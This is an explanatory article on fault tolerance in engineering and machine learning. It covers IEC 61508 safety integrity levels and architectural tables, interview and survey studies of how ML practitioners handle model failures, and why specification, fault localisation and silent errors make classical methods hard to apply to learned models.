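# Frameworks for designing fault-tolerant machine-learning systems: what exists and what is missing

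## What is fault tolerance, and what does an established design framework look like?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering acceptable service when some of its parts go wrong. Engineers build it into aircraft controls, railway signals and space probes, where nobody can stop to make a repair or where one wrong output can kill someone. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the field's vocabulary and came out of work that began with a joint committee on terminology in 1980. It distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech.

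### From fault to failure

A fault is the defect or outside disturbance that can cause an error. An error is an incorrect state or value inside the system. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service to its users.

Suppose an electronic controller protects a pressure tank by opening a relief valve above 10 bar. A charged particle strikes its memory and flips one bit, which is the fault. This changes the stored limit from binary 01010 to 11010, or from 10 to 26 bar, and the wrong value is the error. The error has no effect for weeks because the pressure stays near 8 bar. When the pressure rises to 12 bar, the valve stays shut, which is the failure.

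Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or redundancy (extra components or computations that would be unnecessary if nothing ever went wrong) may compensate for it. If the controller does fail, its failure is a fault in the plant that contains it, and a purely mechanical relief valve beside the electronic one would prevent that fault from making the plant fail. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

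A programmer who typed 26 instead of 10 would have produced the same wrong limit. This development fault stays dormant until a pressure between the two values activates it, and unlike the particle's damage, it is in every copy of the controller. The specification can also be wrong. Avizienis and colleagues define failure against what the system should do rather than its written specification, so a controller that follows a bad specification exactly still fails. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only by their consequences.

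### Four means, and the steps of tolerance

Avizienis and colleagues sort the means of making a system dependable into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out, through coding rules or shielding. Fault removal finds and corrects them, mostly by testing and verification. Fault forecasting estimates how many remain and their likely effects. Some faults will be present anyway, and fault tolerance keeps them from causing failures. No group is enough on its own. Prevention doesn't keep out every fault, testing misses some, and a correction can introduce a new one. The mechanisms that provide tolerance need testing too, because the people who build them can make mistakes.

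Tolerance normally starts with detection. The controller could store a check code beside the pressure limit and detect, after the bit flip, that the two no longer match. Containment then keeps the wrong value from reaching other components. A unit that checks itself and withholds its output when the check fails gives the designer a clear boundary for containment. To recover, the system may then roll back to an earlier saved state, or roll forward to a new state without the error, for instance by loading a default limit. Afterwards it can diagnose the faulty part, isolate it and reconfigure itself to work without it.

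With enough redundancy, the system can instead mask the error without interruption. If three memories each store the limit, a majority vote returns 10 even when one of them is wrong. But masking also hides the gradual loss of spare parts until too few are left, so practical designs combine it with detection.

Three identical copies help against the particle, which damages only one of them, but not against the typing mistake, because all three output 26. Engineers use design diversity against such faults, meaning redundant copies that are built differently and so may fail differently. One form is N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Another is the recovery block, in which an alternative program takes over when a check rejects the first one's result.

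What a system can tolerate depends on what its designers assumed would go wrong. Avizienis and colleagues measure the effectiveness of a technique by its coverage, the probability that it works given that an error or fault of the relevant class has occurred. They attribute imperfect coverage either to faults in the mechanism itself or to a difference between the faults the designers assumed and those that occur in operation. A typical example of such a difference is a common-mode failure, in which several redundant components fail on the same input or from the same cause although the designers assumed they would fail independently. Adding hardware does not correct a wrong assumption. If a check misses one error in a hundred, it will still miss that error however many spares are available.

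### What the system does after a fault

Some systems can stop when a fault occurs: the tank controller can open the valve and wait for a technician, but an aircraft in flight cannot do anything similar. Engineers have names for these different behaviours, but Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that the automotive safety standards largely left the terms undefined and that published definitions overlapped. For example, some writers call a system fail-operational even when it provides only minimal service.

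Their own definitions depend on whether the system remains in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified function, and how well it does so. For a combination of faults *f*, *p*<sub>a</sub>(*f*) is the performance still available, and *p*<sub>nom</sub> is the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system. A fail-operational system stays safe and keeps providing its function with *p*<sub>a</sub>(*f*) ≥ *p*<sub>nom</sub>. A fail-degraded system, which others call gracefully degrading, also stays safe and keeps working, but with *p*<sub>a</sub>(*f*) < *p*<sub>nom</sub>. A familiar example is the limp-home mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined safe state. Any other system is fail-unsafe.

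One of their examples is a car with electronic steering in which two motors turn the steering rack. If a fault occurs in motor A and a protective mechanism forces its torque to zero, motor A is fail-safe. If motor B alone can then supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

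A label holds only for the set of faults it is stated to cover. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single combination of faults outside that set invalidates a label given to a whole system. Aerospace specifications reflect this with labels such as FO/FS, which means that a system must remain operational after a first fault and safe after a second.

### What turns techniques into a framework

A design framework gives designers an established method for getting from a list of possible faults to an approved system, which a collection of techniques alone does not. It needs a stated fault model, meaning the kinds, number and frequency of faults that the design must tolerate. It also needs rules for the system's structure, a way to calculate what a given structure achieves, and a way to test whether the built system achieves it. Finally, the people who approve systems have to accept the result.

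IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) functional-safety standard, has all five. It applies to electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as emergency shut-down in a chemical plant, and its hardware part dates back to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1999). The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains the level as a target probability of dangerous failure for a defined safety function. Each higher level divides the permitted probability by ten. Even at SIL 4, IEC allows no claim for a single system below an average probability of 10<sup>-5</sup> of failing when called upon or, for systems in continuous or frequent use, 10<sup>-9</sup> dangerous failures per hour.

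An annex contains the fault model, which lists the hardware faults that the designer has to consider, and further tables cover processing units, memory, clocks, power supplies and sensors. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives an example technique for calculating the probability of hardware failure, a worked example of diagnostic coverage and a method for failures with a common cause. Separate clauses govern integration, verification and validation, the stages at which engineers test the system against its requirements. Engineers test the tolerance mechanisms by fault injection, which means introducing faults on purpose and checking whether the system handles them.

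Acceptance depends on a functional safety assessment. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that industry follows the standard worldwide, and that manufacturers can use it to support a declaration of conformity with European product law even though it is not a harmonised European standard.

### The table that limits the claim

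The rules for structure are the most instructive of the five because they fit into a small table. A designer looks up two properties of a subsystem there to find the highest integrity level that anyone may claim for a safety function that uses the subsystem.

One entry is the hardware fault tolerance. A value of *N* means that *N* + 1 faults could cause the loss of the safety function, so a single controller has the value 0, and a pair of which either can do the job has the value 1. The other entry is the safe failure fraction, the share of the subsystem's failures that are either harmless or caught by its diagnostics:

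safe failure fraction = (rate of safe failures + rate of detected dangerous failures) / total failure rate

The failures in this formula are failures of components, which makes them faults from the point of view of the safety function.

IEC gives one version of the table for simple subsystems (type A) and a stricter one for complex subsystems (type B). To qualify as type A, a subsystem must have components with well-defined failure modes, its behaviour under fault conditions must be completely determinable, and there must be enough dependable field data to support the claimed failure rates. If any of these is missing, the subsystem belongs to type B, as microprocessor-based devices typically do. The limits for type B in the 1999 text are these:

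| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose the tank controller fails 1,000 times in a billion hours of operation. Of these failures, 500 are safe because they open the valve needlessly, 300 are dangerous but caught by the diagnostics, and 200 are dangerous and go unnoticed. The safe failure fraction is (500 + 300) / 1,000, or 80%, which puts the controller in the second row. On its own, it can support a claim of SIL 1. If the designer adds controllers so that any one of them can open the valve, the limit rises to SIL 2 with two controllers and SIL 3 with three. If better diagnostics caught 120 of the 200 unnoticed failures, the fraction would rise to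 92%, and a single controller could support a claim of SIL 2 without extra hardware.

Further rules determine the level of a whole system. If a sensor, a controller and a valve form a chain, the weakest component limits the level of the chain. If two paths can each perform the function, the designer takes the higher of their levels and adds one. In an example from IEC, a SIL 2 path and a SIL 1 path together reach SIL 3, but both feed a shared subsystem that reaches only SIL 2, so the complete system is also limited to SIL 2.

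The designer has to satisfy these architectural constraints as well as the probability requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that without such limits, a designer could use an over-optimistic failure probability to justify too simple a structure.

It has also lasted, as the second edition, published in 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft hardware part that IEC (2025) put to a vote keeps a table for each type and adds requirements on common-cause failures.

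### An entry for a neural network

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, often a neural network, whose internal numbers come from data rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts those numbers until the function fits a set of examples. Inference applies the finished model to new inputs.

Suppose that such a model took over control of the tank and used readings from a dozen sensors to determine when to open the valve. The table covers hardware, so it has a place for the chip the model runs on, because engineers can estimate how often chips fail and in what ways, but it has no place for the learned function. The standard handles software in a separate part, which prescribes how to develop it, because software faults are systematic. Every copy of the software contains them, and they cause a failure whenever a triggering input occurs. IEC says in the draft that the probability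 of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but a developer who has met all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate.

That arrangement assumes that developers can predict how their software will behave, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies this assumption as the point where learned systems diverge from the standard. Operational evidence is also hard to obtain. The same paper cites an estimate of 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> failure-free hours for SIL 4, roughly 34,000 years for a single system running continuously.

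*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) nevertheless offers a way to calculate a failure rate, by treating a model's output like the reading of an imprecise sensor. If the errors in an estimated distance follow a normal distribution, one can compute how often they leave the safe range and compare that with the limit for each SIL. The result is only as accurate as the assumed distribution, which is not guaranteed to hold on inputs unlike those used to measure it. Redundancy had received even less attention at the time. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) mapped the published methods onto the standard's software lifecycle and found none for defending against common-cause failure.

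To place a neural network in the table, a designer needs to know the share of its failures that are safe or detected, which determines the row, and the number of faults it can suffer before the safety function is lost, which determines the column. Calculating the share requires a list of the ways the network can fail and a check that recognises them. Counting the faults would first require a definition of a single fault in a trained network.

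## Is there really no established framework for machine learning?

The best-known source for the claim that machine learning lacks an established framework for fault tolerance is a Finnish interview study, *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021; journal version January 2022). Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues write that the field "still lacks established frameworks and practices beyond training". This gap covers everything a company needs to build, run and maintain software around a trained model, not just fault tolerance. They are more cautious about fault tolerance itself, and say only that its role and the frameworks for it are still developing.

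### Five interviews in October 2020

The researchers interviewed five practitioners remotely, for about two hours each. All five worked for Finnish companies with international operations. They had between 5 and 20 years of industrial experience with machine learning, in fields such as banking, telecommunications, media and education.

The interviewers began each interview with open questions about the interviewee's projects. They then showed slides of candidate designs and asked whether each one made sense, whether the interviewee had used it and whether it could be useful. Some designs came from papers on machine-learning systems, which often mentioned a design in only one sentence. Others came from the literature on dependable conventional software.

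The interviewees described three kinds of misbehaviour. A model may give a wrong output for certain inputs. It may receive data too poor for a reliable result, such as a record with several empty fields. Or it may decay because the world changes while the model stays the same. As one interviewee put it, "prediction models predict the past". Decay results from distribution shift, which means that the inputs the model receives in use differ statistically from those in its training data.

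Some failures came from outside the model. In one example, an off-by-one error in the surrounding code gave every user of a platform the predictions meant for the previous user. In other cases the model worked as intended, but people used the results for a different purpose. Such problems can stay hidden until well into production, when the only sign may be that revenue fails to rise.

All five interviewees stressed that how much this matters depends on the use. An error in a medical device can kill a patient, whereas a bad video recommendation means, in one interviewee's words, "looking stupid". Another interviewee's system could register a user who liked sports and fashion as both a man and a woman, and this had caused no significant trouble.

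### What the interviewees used, rejected and added

All five brought up monitoring the input distribution, a design the researchers had not proposed. The system tracks statistics such as the average and standard deviation over a period, and alerts the developers when these statistics drift from their earlier values.

The interviewees often recommended the same for outputs, though they showed little support for the researchers' suggestion of comparing single outputs with historical data. If a model that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves every one, the developers should know. The interviewees thought teams checked for such changes too rarely. This is also not always possible, because developers may not have access to the outputs of a model that runs on someone's personal device.

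Checks on individual inputs were rare. One check, used in banking, replaced an exceptionally high income with a lower figure that was "high enough" and known to work. Only one interviewee had checked for novel inputs, those unlike anything the model had seen before, and valued the check mainly because such inputs make good training data later.

The interviewees thought hard limits on outputs were more useful. For example, a booking system should not put two passengers in the same seat, and executives might refuse to approve a pricing model with no limits on its prices. But they warned against adding many limits, because a developer who restricts the outputs too tightly will get only expected results.

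The researchers had also proposed recovery blocks and voting. Four of the five interviewees had seen voting in use, usually hidden inside a single large model. The interviewees were less interested in recovery blocks than in choosing a model in advance to suit the type of input. Two said they preferred a "multi-armed bandit", in which several models share the incoming requests and those that do best, for instance by attracting the most clicks, gradually receive a larger share. A new model can start with a small share, which limits the damage if it is bad. But the system must be able to measure success, and it needs time to learn from the results. A medical device does not have that time.

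They dismissed recovery blocks made of identical copies of a model as better suited to problems in the machines that run the model. They also saw little use for monitoring processor load, except during development. Instead, they added simple fallbacks for when a system detects an error. The system can alert a person, discard the result or give a default output, such as the most popular items on the front page of a media site.

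Myllyaho and colleagues turned these views into a table of patterns, here in condensed form:

| Pattern | Strength | Drawback | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on inputs | Cheap; keep out bad data | Need specific knowledge of the model; may solve only small problems | Single outputs must be accurate, and incomplete or out-of-range inputs cause trouble |
| Novelty check on inputs | Reveals gaps in the training data | Hard to say when a new input is a problem | Training data are hard to get |
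| Monitoring of input or output distribution | Warns of a changing environment and a need to retrain | Does not prevent single errors | Inputs change naturally, or their sources are unreliable |
| Hard limits on outputs | Cheap; enforce business and safety rules | Careless limits restrict the results | Rules define which outputs are acceptable |
| Monitoring of resource use | May reveal poor learning in a model that keeps learning | Better suited to development and hardware problems | Tests after deployment |
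| Monitoring of activity inside the model | May reveal wrong outputs | Too little evidence to judge | No recommendation |
| Recovery blocks with different models | Another model can take over | Work only if the system detects the error; heavy computation | High dependability, where simpler fallbacks are inadequate |
| Choice of model by type of input | Each input goes to the most suitable model | Needs enormous knowledge of inputs and models | Inputs come in several forms |
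| Multi-armed bandit | Adapts to change; safer introduction of new models | Needs several models | Inputs change, and the team already has several models |
| Voting | May eliminate surprising errors | Difficult to build; heavy computation | The team has strong data-science skills |
| Simple fallbacks | Cheap and predictable | Cruder results | Nearly everywhere, as a last resort |

The entries are the judgements of experienced people, and nobody measured how many errors a limit caught or whether a bandit ever prevented a failure. The paper is also inconsistent about how common some designs are. Its results describe input checkers as rare in practice, but its conclusion lists input checking among the most used designs.

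### Why projects leave fault tolerance out

The interviewees blamed the commercial immaturity of machine learning more than any technical obstacle. They saw no established way to build and maintain a complete product, so every team had to come up with its own. Customers seldom demanded fault tolerance because they did not know enough about the field. Some were intimidated when a developer raised fault tolerance or quality assurance early in the design, although the system would need both before it went into production.

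The division of labour between data scientists and software engineers made things worse. Many data scientists come from a purely academic background and may not know common software practices such as testing frameworks, yet they often write a lot of ordinary code around the model. Software engineers may not want to touch the model, or may believe they can't. As a result, neither group notices what it could learn from the other. For a long time, people could also correct a model's errors before they had consequences. Two interviewees pointed out that companies had recently begun to hand more critical work to automated systems, which removes this protection.

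Other studies support parts of this account. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2023) starts from consistent reports that companies struggle to bring models into production, and notes that most earlier research on the problem dealt with purely technical aspects rather than teams.

*Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (Serban and Visser, 2021) provides some quantitative evidence of the gap between the professions. The researchers reviewed 42 articles, interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects about the solutions they had adopted. Architects who tested their data tended to test their models too, and those who ran integration tests, which check whether components work together, tended to automate their tests. But the researchers found no association between machine-learning tests and conventional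 ones. One would expect this if data scientists and software engineers worked separately, though a survey of 48 people could easily miss a modest association.

The architects' priorities support the same conclusion. Scalability and hardware constraints were among the main influences on their designs, but the architects did not consider robustness, security and privacy critical.

### How far the claim reaches

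Interviews with five people in one country cannot establish what an entire field lacks. The researchers recruited the five through existing contacts between universities and companies, so they may have similar outlooks. The interviews also took place before companies widely used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. However, each interviewee drew on several projects, and the researchers stopped at five because the last interviews brought no significant new insights. They say that the results are not statistically representative and that their list of patterns may be incomplete.

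Evidence from outside Finland supports the broader complaint. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 141 studies published up to the end of 2020 and concluded that no aspect of software engineering for machine learning had mature tools and techniques. Researchers had studied testing far more than any other topic, but even there engineers had only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support.

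Saria and Subbaswamy made a stronger version of the claim before the Finnish study. In *Tutorial* (2019), their conference overview of safe and reliable machine learning, they wrote that the field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". They contrasted it with bridge building and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to consider safety and can draw on a common discipline of reliability engineering. This was their informed opinion, not a survey result, and it concerned only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

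They found no framework, so they sketched one with three parts, which are preventing failures, identifying them when they occur, and maintaining the model afterwards. Under prevention, they named four sources of failure: unsuitable data, a difference between the training environment and the one in use, a poor choice of model, and documentation so thin that people apply the model to the wrong task. As an example of a change in environment, they cited a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from chest X-rays taken at the hospital that supplied its training data, but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

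The four sources come close to a list of faults, but they lack the numbers and frequencies that an engineering fault model would include. Maintenance remained largely unsolved. Saria and Subbaswamy asked how a team could tell that a model needed an update, and how to update it without making it forget something it had already learned.

### Catalogues of design patterns

Software engineers often pass on their experience as design patterns, which are named, reusable solutions to common problems. In *Studying Software Engineering Patterns for Designing Machine Learning Systems*, Washizaki, Uchida and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in academic papers, books and web pages. They selected 38 documents, extracted 69 patterns and kept the 33 that concerned architecture and design. Most of the 33 deal with how to organise code and data, and some are anti-patterns, meaning habits to avoid.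 Few are obviously related to fault tolerance. One of these is to isolate and validate a model's output, and another is to separate the model from the business logic so that failures in the two are easier to tell apart.

The same researchers asked more than 760 developers at Japanese companies how they designed machine-learning systems. Only nine replied. The researchers had expected few replies because most of the developers did not work with machine learning. Of the eight who said how they ensured qualities such as reliability, six improvised, one followed a process and one used patterns. The response rate was about 1%, so the survey is very weak evidence of how developers usually design these systems.

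*Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) reports that a larger version of the study, published in 2022, surveyed 118 practitioners. In Washizaki's survey data, 31% of practitioners solved design problems ad hoc and did not consciously use patterns. The 2022 version reduced the list to 15 patterns and assigned them nine quality attributes, including security, maintainability and prediction fairness. The nine did not include reliability, the attribute that covers fault tolerance in the international software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010.

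Heiland and colleagues repeated the search with a wider scope and found 70 patterns, 36 adapted from conventional ones and 34 new. Nine of the 70 are in the security and safety category. Most of the patterns (51) appeared only once or twice in their sources. To enter the catalogue, a pattern needed a name, a problem and a solution, so inclusion is evidence that someone described the pattern well enough, but not that it works.

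To connect solutions with their effects, Serban and Visser compiled 20 common challenges, each with a set of solutions, and asked the architects in their survey which ISO/IEC 25010 qualities the solutions improved. Only two of the 20 sets were classed under fault tolerance. They address the uncertainty that a model brings into a system and models that go wrong without warning. Their advice overlaps and includes running several versions of the model, monitoring suitable metrics, and using models whose reasoning a person can follow.

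The architects judged these effects from experience and did not find every solution practical. One reported that tight performance constraints ruled out several versions of a model. Practitioners interviewed before the survey considered the published solutions incomplete. Serban and Visser nevertheless suggest that their results can serve as an "empirical framework" for designing such systems.

The word "framework" has become common in this literature, usually for something narrower than the method IEC 61508 gives designers of safety hardware. *A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems* (Emanuilov and Dimov, 2025) offers calculations, which the catalogues lack. Architects can use its six metrics to compare patterns, but these measure scalability or performance, such as median response time, not what happens after a fault. *Towards systematic trade-off management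 for MLOps* (Indykov, 2025) combines a quality model, architectural tactics and design patterns for MLOps, the practice of deploying and operating models.

### Practice since 2024

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries and found that 70% had encountered problems with models in operation. The largest group of problems (38%) concerned the accuracy and correctness of the outputs. Most respondents preferred automated monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the tools were too complex or did not suit their application. They found alert thresholds hard to set and grew tired of the number of alerts. They also wanted tools that would recommend how to resolve a problem, which suggests that many teams have no settled procedure for responding to a problem once they detect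 it.

The survey's sample is also biased. About two thirds of the respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer people, more than half had at most three years of experience with machine learning, and over a third lived in Pakistan. However, the survey does cover the newer technology that the Finnish interviews missed. Generative AI was the technique that respondents most often said they had experience with.

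Naveed and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners that reported that most models in production had no monitoring. If that is right, the five Finnish interviewees, who all mentioned input monitoring unprompted, were probably ahead of common practice.

Smaller studies describe a similar lack of agreement. Balayn and Yang, in *Faulty or Ready?*, took 18 practitioners through a scenario about failures in a computer-vision model before deployment and found that their workflows varied greatly. An established method would presumably have made them more alike. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups on the information practitioners record about their running systems and also found gaps in current practice.

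Machine learning has no settled method for handling even a computer crash, one of the most familiar faults. Training a large model occupies many machines for a long time, and engineers have a range of mechanisms for surviving the loss of a machine. Yet according to *FailBench* (2026), an engineer who had already decided how to distribute the training had no quantitative basis for choosing among these mechanisms, because earlier studies compared each one mainly with similar ones. *FailBench* therefore tests eight mechanisms on seven training architectures under the same fault schedules, and marks three of the combinations as structurally infeasible.

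Researchers working on quite different systems make similar remarks. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge* that earlier work on models that run on phones, wearables and industrial devices had focused mainly on efficiency and speed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) still presents fault-tolerant engineering of language-model systems as a "paradigm shift".

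### A general method or a set of parts

Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a framework. If a framework has to be a complete method like that of IEC 61508, none of these studies describes one that the field generally accepts for learned models. The technical difficulties are part of the reason, and the standards bodies that could settle the matter are still working on drafts. If a framework only has to organise known solutions and give some guidance on when to use them, designers already have several.

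A designer who followed the Finnish pattern table for the pressure tank's learned controller would add a hard limit that opens the valve above 10 bar whatever the model's output, a monitor for the distribution of the dozen sensor readings, and a simple fallback such as an open valve. This advice is sensible, and a designer could follow it today. IEC 61508 already applies to the hard limit, because it is conventional logic.

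But the limit protects the tank only against dangers that someone can express as a single pressure. Suppose the company installed the model because certain combinations of readings are dangerous at 8 bar, and nobody can write them down as a rule. The designer would depend on the monitor to catch the model's errors, and the pattern table doesn't show how many the monitor would catch.

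## Why do the classical methods not carry over to learned models?

As with the tank, nobody can write down a rule for which of a pedestrian detector's inputs are dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (January 2025) that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking.

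In the tests described by Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, three 2023 cars drove at 25 mph along a dark track, with varying amounts of street lighting, while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of them. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, but a Subaru Forester hit it only once. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like those on a road worker's outfit, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all.

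IIHS tested whole cars, and the cause remains unclear. Suppose the cause was a learned detector that misses people in such clothing. An engineer could point to the fault in the tank controller, a flipped bit or a mistyped number, but it is much harder to say what the fault in the detector is.

### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Classical error detection compares what a component did with what it should have done. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore treats well-defined requirements as a precondition of fault tolerance. The requirement for the relief valve, for example, is that it opens above 10 bar.

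*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists mainly from the aviation, rail and car industries, shows why it is hard to write the same kind of requirement for a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users. Using "person" instead would include them, but the dictionary defines that as "human", and each further definition replaces one vague word with another. The paper concludes that the training data must count as part of the specification.

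If so, a detector that never saw reflective strips in training and misses a road worker may fully meet its specification. The fault is then a gap in the specification, and checking the detector against the specification can't reveal it. IIHS's standard test had a similar gap. Its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version.

Partial specifications are still useful. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, suggests rules such as "a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall". A check based on this rule would reject a lamp post labelled as a person. It would not catch the detector's failure to detect the road worker, because without a detection there is no height to check.

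### The fault has no location

Classical recovery relies on finding the faulty part, but when the detector misses a person wearing reflective strips, the fault could lie in several places. The training set may contain too few people in reflective strips, or the people who labelled the images may have overlooked them. The training objective may count a missed person at 10 metres no more heavily than one at 100. The network may process images at a resolution that turns the strips into unconnected specks. The problem may also start in the camera. David Kidd, who wrote the IIHS study, thought that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". Correcting any one of these faults might prevent the miss.

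*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults found in developers' posts and bug reports and in interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. In a follow-up survey of 21 developers, at least half had experienced each of 13 categories, out of the 15 they were asked about. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the taxonomy contains 92 types of fault, but a single repair doesn't always correspond to a single type. If a developer changes both the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training) and the last layer of the network in one repair, the benchmark study records two faults. A designer who wants to state how many faults a system tolerates needs a more consistent way of counting them.

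The difficulty grows when several models work in sequence. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examines a system that writes captions for photographs. One component names the objects it finds, a second uses those names to write candidate sentences, and a third picks the best sentence. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. All three components contributed to the error: the first gave "blender" a low score of 0.57, the second built an implausible sentence around the word, and the third chose that sentence anyway.

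To find out which component mattered most, the researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. The gains were 18% for the first component, 3% for the second and 27% for the third, although the system's designers had expected the first to matter more than the third. Some corrections made the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list. The sentence-writing component then assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and described a person instead.

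Classical repair assumes that replacing a bad part with a good one doesn't harm the system. But if a car's tracking component has adapted to patterns in its detector's output, replacing the detector with a better one may make the car perform worse.

### Errors are silent and often confident

Conventional programs often fail in detectable ways. They crash, run past a time limit or return a value that fails its check code. A neural network carries out much the same arithmetic for every image and normally returns an output in the right format, even when that output is wrong. When a network that detects people misses a lone road worker, it returns an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty road.

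*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) notes that later processing may have more trouble catching a miss than a false alarm, even though the miss may be more dangerous. A false alarm is easier to catch because it produces an output that another component can examine.

Many models also attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. In a well-calibrated detector, about 80% of the objects with a score of 0.8 are there. A designer could reject outputs with low scores, but a high score does not guarantee a sensible input. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) started with random noise and altered it step by step until a network that reads house numbers assigned full confidence to a digit of their choice. For one of their two networks, the finished images still looked mostly like noise, with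 only some digits faintly visible, yet a check on the confidence score would have accepted them all.

The researchers constructed these images, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a camera would capture similar ones. The score can't help with the missed road worker in any case, because the detector produced no object to score.

### Some errors need no defect

A programmer who finds a wrong output in conventional software can usually assume that somebody made a mistake. As *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out, a misclassification by a learned model doesn't necessarily mean that there is a bug, because no such model can guarantee that every classification is right.

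Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error that are part of learning itself. The kind of model the team chose may be unable to represent the true relationship exactly (approximation error). The training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the best model for the sample differs from the best model overall (estimation error). The training procedure may stop at a good solution rather than the best one (optimisation error). Each error is a distance between two functions. The approximation error is the distance between the best model of the chosen kind and the true relationship, which is unknown, so a team can't measure this error directly.

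The resulting error rate can be high by the standards of safety engineering. In an example from the white paper, a detector fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, with about one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails once every 1,000 hours. Even the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous operation. Not every miss is dangerous, since the car may be slow or the person may be standing safely on the pavement, but even the countryside failure rate is 100 times this limit.

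Preventing and removing faults therefore can't be enough, and something outside the model has to handle the remaining errors. Salay and colleagues reach the same conclusion for functions with high safety requirements, where they think more or better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate acceptable.

A single missed pedestrian may thus not result from a fault that anyone could remove. But a car that fails to slow in every run where the pedestrian wears reflective strips has a systematic weakness, and an average error rate would hide it if such clothing were rare in the test data.

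### Behaviour changes while the code stays the same

Suppose the manufacturer adds photographs of road workers to the training set and retrains the detector. Retraining may change every parameter, even though nobody has edited the code. The new detector may recognise the strips but miss a person the old one recognised. Salay and colleagues warn that training can produce a different solution even when the data stay the same, and that two solutions may behave alike but differ greatly in structure. This makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

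The world can also change while the model stays the same. If a city gives its street cleaners new uniforms with reflective strips, a detector that met its safety target in spring may fall short of it in autumn. Hardware wears out at a rate engineers can estimate. Conventional software does not change on its own, although a change in its surroundings can activate an old fault. The detector has no fixed failure rate that an engineer could measure once and use in a calculation, because the rate depends on who is on the street.

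One could say that the detector had the fault from the start, or that the fault occurred when the uniforms appeared. The choice affects the fault model, because designers must list the learned model's weaknesses in advance under the first view and the ways the world may change under the second. Delseny and colleagues take the second view, counting operating conditions unlike those in training as a fault that occurs during operation.

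### Is a wrong output simply a software failure?

Salay and colleagues accept that learned components have faults of their own, for example in the training set or the network structure, but deny that these components fail in new ways. Such a fault can only raise the error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input, and most software failures take the same form. They conclude that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one, and that the existing ISO 26262 recommendations apply.

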